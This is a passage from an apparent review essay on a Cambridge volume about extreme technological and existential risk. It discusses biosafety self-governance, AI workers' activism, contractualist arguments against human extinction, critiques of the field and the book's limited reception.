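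Avin and colleagues also recommend strengthening systems that many disasters would threaten, such as power and food. This reduces the need for foresight, since a food supply that can survive a failed harvest is useful whether war or a changing climate causes the failure. But the approach does not give probabilities, and analysts can connect almost any social problem to some critical system, so a government would still need another way to decide what to do first. Avin and colleagues do not test whether people who think in systems identify more risks than people who list hazards.

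### Who is responsible for biological risk?

Early warning achieves little if nobody is responsible for acting on it. Rhodes writes about responsibility for biological risk in chapter 6. The nearest free substitute is a slide deck from a talk she gave four years before the book came out, which British Pugwash (2020) published. British Pugwash is the UK branch of a movement that scientists founded to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons and other threats.

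In the slides, Rhodes asks scientists to do much more than keep their own laboratories safe. They should press governments to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and take part in scientific reviews and policy advice. They should also uphold norms against misuse and help decide how to handle research that could assist an attacker. Several of these duties depend on other people, since only governments can agree to the stronger treaty that scientists lobby for.

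In *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, Sundaram (2023) considers how far scientists can govern themselves. She rejects the choice between leaving science to the market and directing it from above. The market cannot deal with extinction, because no insurer could pay out afterwards. She also doubts that any single solution imposed from above would work, because scientific fields and the pressures on scientists vary so much.

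The best-known case of self-governance is the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and they voluntarily paused some experiments before anyone was harmed. At the conference they agreed to match the containment of each experiment to its estimated risk, and their recommendations became the basis for much later regulation. Sundaram also reports criticisms of the conference. About 150 molecular biologists attended, with a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, and the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. The scientists may also have been trying to prevent outsiders from imposing stricter rules.

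Her own research is on "DIY biologists", who work outside universities and companies. Many of their community laboratories interview applicants, require people to work in pairs or groups, and make members accept a code of ethics. This is useful evidence that the field isn't lawless, but it comes from people who joined a laboratory and agreed to talk to a researcher, whereas the worry is about somebody who would do neither. National biosafety law also applies to these laboratories, so they don't show what self-governance could achieve alone.

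Sundaram wants universities to teach science students about existential risk and professional bodies to treat global responsibility as part of their ethics. She recognises that awareness is not enough, because a doctoral student in the natural sciences usually depends on a supervisor for money, equipment and a research topic, and so may be unable to object.

### How AI researchers and workers gained influence

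Power is central to Belfield's account of AI. His chapter, which covers 2012 to 2022, is not open access, so the details here come from a free earlier paper, *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020), which covers 2013 to 2019.

Belfield defines the AI community broadly to include researchers, engineers, students, campaigners and some other technology workers. He uses "activism" to mean anything from private conversations with officials to strikes. His account therefore covers people who try to stop their employers, as well as responsible innovation by developers.

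His most prominent example is Google. In March 2018 the public learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The next month 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles. In October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

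Another case began in April 2018, when 50 people pledged to boycott the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). They feared that a centre it had set up with the arms company Hanwha Systems would develop autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without human control. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. The boycott may have changed KAIST's plans or only cleared up a misunderstanding.

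Belfield explains the community's influence partly by its expertise. He describes it as an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and a common policy aim. Nuclear scientists and strategists played a similar role in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Drawing on the political scientist Mai'a Cross, he lists five conditions that help such a group to persuade:

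- the issue is uncertain and prominent
- the group has access to decision-makers
- there are respected data, and the group's aims fit existing institutions
- policy is still at an early or technical stage
- the group is credible and more united than its opponents.

He thought that AI researchers largely met all five, but he expected the debate to become more political and its terms more fixed.

He also points to AI workers' bargaining power. Companies could not easily replace them, and specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. A company such as Google also needs the public's goodwill more than Palantir does, because Palantir relies on a few large clients. The workers' position was weakened because few belonged to a union and non-disclosure agreements limited what they could say in public, even after they had left.

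The two cases fit different explanations. Google's employees could threaten to leave, but the KAIST protesters could withhold only their collaboration and approval, so their professional standing must have mattered more than their value as staff.

Belfield's evidence for either explanation is suggestive at best. He chose his cases to illustrate the activism, and in most of them a concession followed a protest, which doesn't prove that the protest caused it. He concedes that campaigns by employees of Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce against work for US immigration agencies were less clearly successful. Many of those workers presumably had scarce skills too, so bargaining power cannot fully explain why some campaigns succeed. Even at Google the victory was limited in scope. Within months employees were protesting against a secret project to build a censored search engine for China, and two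 of them complained that fighting one project at a time was unsustainable.

### Belfield's outlook in 2026

Belfield left the future open. He thought it would depend on whether the community stayed united and whether skilled workers remained scarce.

An open letter from July 2026 is good evidence that people at rival AI companies can agree on a policy. A thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed it, according to Washenko's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (2026). ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that they wanted the US government to slow AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up. The signatories included vice presidents at Meta and Google, according to WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development*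 (2026).

But three times as many people had signed the Maven letter at Google alone. They were also asking their employer to drop one contract, which management could do by itself, whereas the people who signed the 2026 letter asked a government to restrain an industry. Scarce skills give workers much less leverage over a government than over an employer.

Events at Google DeepMind in London support what Belfield said about the workers' weaknesses. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports growing frustration there with legally binding limits on what staff may say in public. The staff are also about to vote on a union that would negotiate for 1,200 people. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, attributes much of the push for a union to concern about the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology, and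 reports that the organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Eight years after the Maven protest, Google's workers are still contesting military uses of AI. A union could replace one-off protests with a permanent arrangement, but winning the vote would only entitle it to negotiate for the right to refuse projects.

Scarcity may give people who work on AI less leverage over their employers in future. Belfield worried that a growing supply of graduates would make these workers easier to replace, but his 2020 paper does not consider that AI could replace them. As AI systems take over more programming and research, a resignation or strike will disrupt the company less.

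On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The announcement came four months after the workers' letter, but the timing alone does not show that the letter influenced the decision.

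This is a plain case of responsible innovation, since a developer slowed its own work for safety. It also shows a limit of Belfield's analysis. In an appendix he describes employees, management and government as "veto players", any of whom can block a change by withholding agreement. A veto helps workers who want to keep their company out of weapons research, because the research can't happen without their co-operation. It is much less useful for slowing AI down, because development is already under way and continues at other companies if one stops. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

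## Why these risks deserve priority, and how the book has been received

Anyone who asks governments to spend money on unlikely catastrophes has to explain why the money should not go to people who are sick or hungry now. In chapter 5, Beard and Kaczmarek approach this question through a social contract between generations, with obligations to the past, to the future and to humanity as a whole. The chapter is not free to read, so the arguments here come from their separate papers on extinction. These cover the same three kinds of obligation, but the chapter may combine them differently.

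### Counting future lives

The usual argument for putting extinction first counts the people who would never be born. On this view, the value of making extinction less likely is

Δp × N × v

where Δp is the reduction in the probability of extinction, N is the number of people still to come if humanity survives, and v is the average value of a life. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a trillion people with good lives are still to come. Reducing the risk by one in a million is then worth a million lives. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the same reduction is worth 8,000.

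Beard and Kaczmarek explain in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019) that some philosophers think the argument should influence even people who doubt it. Someone who gives only a 1% chance to the view that future lives count in this way must still count an expected 10,000 future lives, more than the figure for everyone now alive. But the result depends almost entirely on N, which nobody knows, and a large enough N would justify almost any sacrifice by the living.

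### Obligations to people who may never exist

The contract approach starts from what individuals can demand of one another. Beard and Kaczmarek use the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only because of what it does to some individual, not because the universe as a whole would contain less good.

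This seems to leave out people who are never born. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that a principle permitting us not to create someone puts no burden on that person, because they never exist. She thinks extinction would still be wrong because of its effects on people who do exist, such as early death.

Beard and Kaczmarek reply that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. They borrow the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea that being alive can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. The objection to extinction can then be made on behalf of the people who would have lived and been glad of it. The best support for this view is that most people think we would wrong a child by knowingly creating it to live a life worse than nothing. If existence can be bad for someone, it is hard to see why it can't also be good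 for someone.

This argument could prove too much, because almost everything people do affects who is born later. If everyone who was never born as a result had an ordinary complaint, hardly any act would be permissible. Beard and Kaczmarek therefore treat a claim to exist as different in kind from a living person's claim to a better life. A contractualist can then say that even a huge benefit to possible people does not outweigh a smaller one to actual people.

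Johann Frick, another contractualist, defends the intuition that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. He points out that when officials value safer roads, they count the lives saved but not the descendants the survivors will have. Beard and Kaczmarek think officials do this because nobody can tell how those descendants' lives will go, and note that officials also ignore descendants who will be miserable. Frick's intuition also has a strange consequence. If good lives count for nothing and terrible ones count against, then adding 99 people with good lives and one with a terrible life makes the world worse.

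Beard and Kaczmarek admit that their argument shows only that contractualists may accept claims from possible people, not that they must. To avoid forbidding nearly everything, they allow that a claim to exist can weigh very little. This weakens their conclusion, because even a trillion such claims may then not amount to a priority. Scanlon's theory makes the problem worse because it compares individuals' complaints one at a time instead of simply adding them up.

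### Obligations to the past

Their more original argument concerns the dead. If everyone alive agreed to let humanity end, nobody living would have a complaint, and on Finneron-Burns's view nobody unborn would either. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) that the decision would still wrong those who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

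They illustrate this with a liver transplant. Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. Kaczmarek and Beard expect readers to agree that Jeff has wronged Michael. As Kaczmarek and Beard restate it in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, the general rule has two parts:

- Someone makes a great sacrifice that duty does not require, reasonably judging that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good.
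- If the other person then fails to promote that good, this wrongs the one who made the sacrifice.

In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns criticised the argument. One of her objections is that people can betray a trust only if they agreed to it, and nobody can make an agreement with the dead. If someone gives the neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will start a college fund for their children, and they spend it on a new kitchen, she thinks they betray nobody. Kaczmarek and Beard think the neighbours betray the donor, but have an adequate excuse if they badly want a change, because the college fund would require a sacrifice of their own. On their view, the donor trusts the neighbours to respond to moral reasons, and this kind of trust needs no agreement.

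Finneron-Burns also finds it unclear when a sacrifice has become worthwhile. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile. How much people owe depends on how much more worthwhile they could make it, how great a burden this would be for them, and how far they are disposed to bear such burdens anyway. Nobody has to give up more than the original donor did.

The transplant case is persuasive partly because Jeff accepted the liver. People are born into what earlier generations leave them, so they do not accept it in the same way. Many who made sacrifices were also presumably thinking of their children or their country, not of people ten thousand years in the future. Kaczmarek and Beard can reply that the duty does not depend on the donor's hopes, but then they need to explain how far into the future it extends.

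The argument also assumes that future lives would be good for the people who live them. Otherwise humanity's survival would do less to make past sacrifices worthwhile. Finneron-Burns calls this assumption unsupported. Kaczmarek and Beard defend it by noting that many people alive today would not have been born if the Cold War had turned nuclear, yet they are grateful to those who helped prevent this, such as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. This gives the assumption some support, but Kaczmarek and Beard acknowledge in a footnote that people can also be grateful for something because it was good in itself.

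### Obligations to humanity as a whole

Frick thinks extinction would be wrong because of what it would mean for humanity as a whole, and Beard and Kaczmarek broadly agree. Frick imagines a world in which each generation dies and vanishes without trace before the next is born. The species survives, but its history, traditions and relationships between parents and children are lost. Humanity's value therefore cannot lie only in how long it lasts. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) makes the related argument that extinction would be unfortunate because it would leave important business undone, whatever the loss of future welfare.

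This reasoning also explains why a collapse that left some people alive but destroyed their culture could be a disaster of the same kind. But the reasoning is hard to reconcile with Scanlon's theory, because the value of a whole species seems to be an impersonal value, which his theory excludes.

### Can people who cannot bargain be parties to a contract?

If a contract is a bargain for mutual advantage, future people cannot be parties to it, because they cannot reward the living for restraint or punish them for recklessness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, this imbalance is permanent, whereas power among people alive at the same time can shift.

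Scanlon's version does not have this problem, because it requires only that we be able to justify a principle to each person it affects. Babies cannot bargain either, but adults still owe them decent treatment. If waste we bury today poisons people in 2200, they can object even though they had nothing to offer us. The debt to the past does not require a bargain with the future either, because the living owe it to people who have already made their sacrifices.

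Extinction is the hardest case for contractualism because the future people who would have objected to it would never exist. Contractualism therefore protects future people better against bad lives than against never existing. Its most secure argument for preventing extinction is that extinction would kill eight billion people, and the claims of the dead and the unborn can only add to that argument.

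In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek also reject the idea that the far future should outweigh everything else. They argue that moral concern for future wellbeing should fall over time, for reasons that include equality and people's special duties to those close to them. If concern fell by 1% a year (an invented rate), a life 500 years from now would count for less than 1% of a life today, and an endless future at today's level of wellbeing would be worth only about 100 years of the present. At 0.01% a year, it would be worth about 10,000 years. The choice of rate therefore matters as much here as N does in the argument from future lives.

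### The seven questions in the closing chapter

Even a convincing case for preventing extinction does not tell researchers which dangers to work on, or how. The closing chapter, by Sundaram and colleagues, has a section called "Seven Questions about Managing Extreme Technological Risk". In *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, the 2022 paper that is probably an earlier version, the questions are:

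1. How can researchers choose which risks to prioritise?
2. How or why can they put extreme technological risk ahead of other global problems, and what harm might the field do?
3. What are the different ways to study and manage these risks?
4. How can the field pursue a coherent scientific approach?
5. How should it try to influence the world so as to reduce the risks?
6. How diverse is the field, and how would greater diversity help it?
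7. How can it best reflect on these questions, and communicate about them, as it grows?

The 2022 abstract only explores how and why people might respond differently, without offering definitive answers. In work with other colleagues, the chapter's three authors have taken clearer positions on some of the questions, although they may not repeat those positions in the book.

Liu, Lauta and Maas, in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, consider it unhelpful to focus on explosive catastrophes that could kill everyone at once. They want researchers to also study vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that make a society easy to damage, and exposures, the ways people end up in harm's way. This is a reasonable correction, but it lengthens the list of things to study without ranking them.

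Ranking these risks requires more than judging how bad each would be. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports what 272 experts thought about the severity of AI risks, who is most vulnerable to them and who is responsible for dealing with them. The survey did not cover whether anyone could reduce the risks, or at what cost, though the researchers recognise that this matters. A moderate risk may be very easy to fix, while a catastrophic one that nobody knows how to reduce may call for a moratorium or for society to adapt. Price's rule also depends on whether a risk can be reduced, because it counts only the loss that action would avert.

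Liu and colleagues warn that researchers in the field can also do harm by making imperfect recommendations. A similar concern arose outside the field over the bird flu experiments, which Smith defended as a way to prepare for a pandemic and Lipsitch feared would cause one.

In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three waves. The first grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. The second came with effective altruism and its concern for the long-term future. Researchers in the third pay more attention to how risks interact and draw on a wider range of values.

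*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), a review that Sundaram and Kemp co-wrote, contrasts research on single hazards with research on how hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response combine. For example, a researcher who studied only the volcano would miss much of the risk from an eruption that ruins harvests. The ash is the hazard, the people who depend on those harvests are exposed to it, and small food reserves make them vulnerable. If governments then ban food exports, their response could turn a shortage into a famine.

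### Cremer and Kemp's critique

Some of the sharpest criticism of the field comes from its own members. One example is *Democratising Risk* (2021), a critique by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. Cremer was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Kemp wrote the Cambridge volume's chapter on foresight.

They criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they consider the most influential in the field. It combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism, the view that the best world has the greatest sum of wellbeing, and strong longtermism, the view that the most important thing about our actions is their effect on the far future. On this approach, permanently failing to develop advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if everyone lived comfortably.

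Cremer and Kemp worry that researchers may build such values into analyses that affect people who do not share them. They also fear "securitisation", in which leaders present a subject as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures. In the 2024 version of *Democratising Risk*, they discuss "response risk", the danger from the response to a threat. They propose separating ethical questions about extinction from the study of how it might happen, using up-to-date risk assessment methods, making the field more diverse, and making its policy recommendations more democratic.

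Defenders can reply that the case for reducing these risks does not need all three commitments. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord base their argument on uncertainty about which moral theory is right, and people who reject utilitarianism can still accept Kaczmarek and Beard's argument from our debt to the past.

There is also a reason not to separate ethics fully from the study of risk. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen points out that the importance of reducing extinction risk depends largely on how good the future would be. Researchers can estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic without settling that question, but a government may need to settle it when deciding whether to spend its next billion on pandemics or malaria.

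Longtermists also disagree about what to prioritise. *Maxipok*, a principle Bostrom suggested, makes reducing existential risk the sole priority for altruists who give equal weight to people at all times. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, argues that many other actions can also substantially improve the long-term future. An exclusive focus on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or far worse, with little in between. The paper's argument answers a charge of dogmatism, but not Cremer and Kemp's complaint about whose values count, because it still assumes a long-term view.

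Their democratic remedy also has limits. Voting can establish which risks citizens are willing to run, but not how likely those risks are. Future people cannot vote, so a more democratic process could still neglect them.

### How the book has been received

The book seems to have attracted very little public attention. Web searches for reviews found only catalogue entries, the publisher's pages and booksellers' listings. The book's record in the bibliographic database EconPapers, last updated in March 2026, shows no citations, and neither do the records for chapters 5 and 8. This is weak evidence, because EconPapers focuses on economics and a record without citations may only mean that nobody has counted them. The searches did not cover syllabuses, so they could have missed lecturers who use the book.

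Work that circulated before the book has drawn more response. Price's argument about cold fusion attracted public criticism and bets years earlier. Cambridge University Press counts nine citations of *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, but at least six come from Finneron-Burns, Knutzen, and Beard and Kaczmarek themselves. The debate is real but small, and it concerns the article rather than chapter 5.

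*A primer and some reflections on recent CSER work* (Maas, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave a personal overview of the centre's research. Later that year, *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* (Deogin, 2022) called for a wider range of methods in the field. Both posts discuss the book's subjects but appeared well before it.

The centre's two open-access volumes are much easier to obtain. Open Book Publishers released *The Era of Global Risk* in 2023 and *An Anthology of Global Risk* in 2024, and both are free to download and to share non-commercially. Beard, Kemp, Maas and Sundaram all have work in one or both, so readers can find many of the book's ideas there for free. The anthology also reprints Cremer and Kemp's critique as its second chapter. The book's cost may explain some of the lack of discussion about it, but probably not all, since Price's chapter has been free as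 a preprint since 2022.

Free access helps a work find readers but isn't enough by itself. Cremer and Kemp's paper has had about 4,400 downloads from the free repository SSRN, although its attack on a well-known movement must account for some of them.

*Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) reviews the field for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council. Such a review could bring the book's advice to governments, but whether it draws on the book is unconfirmed. Even if it does, that would be little evidence of wider influence, because Sundaram and Mani both work at CSER and Sundaram co-wrote two of the book's chapters.
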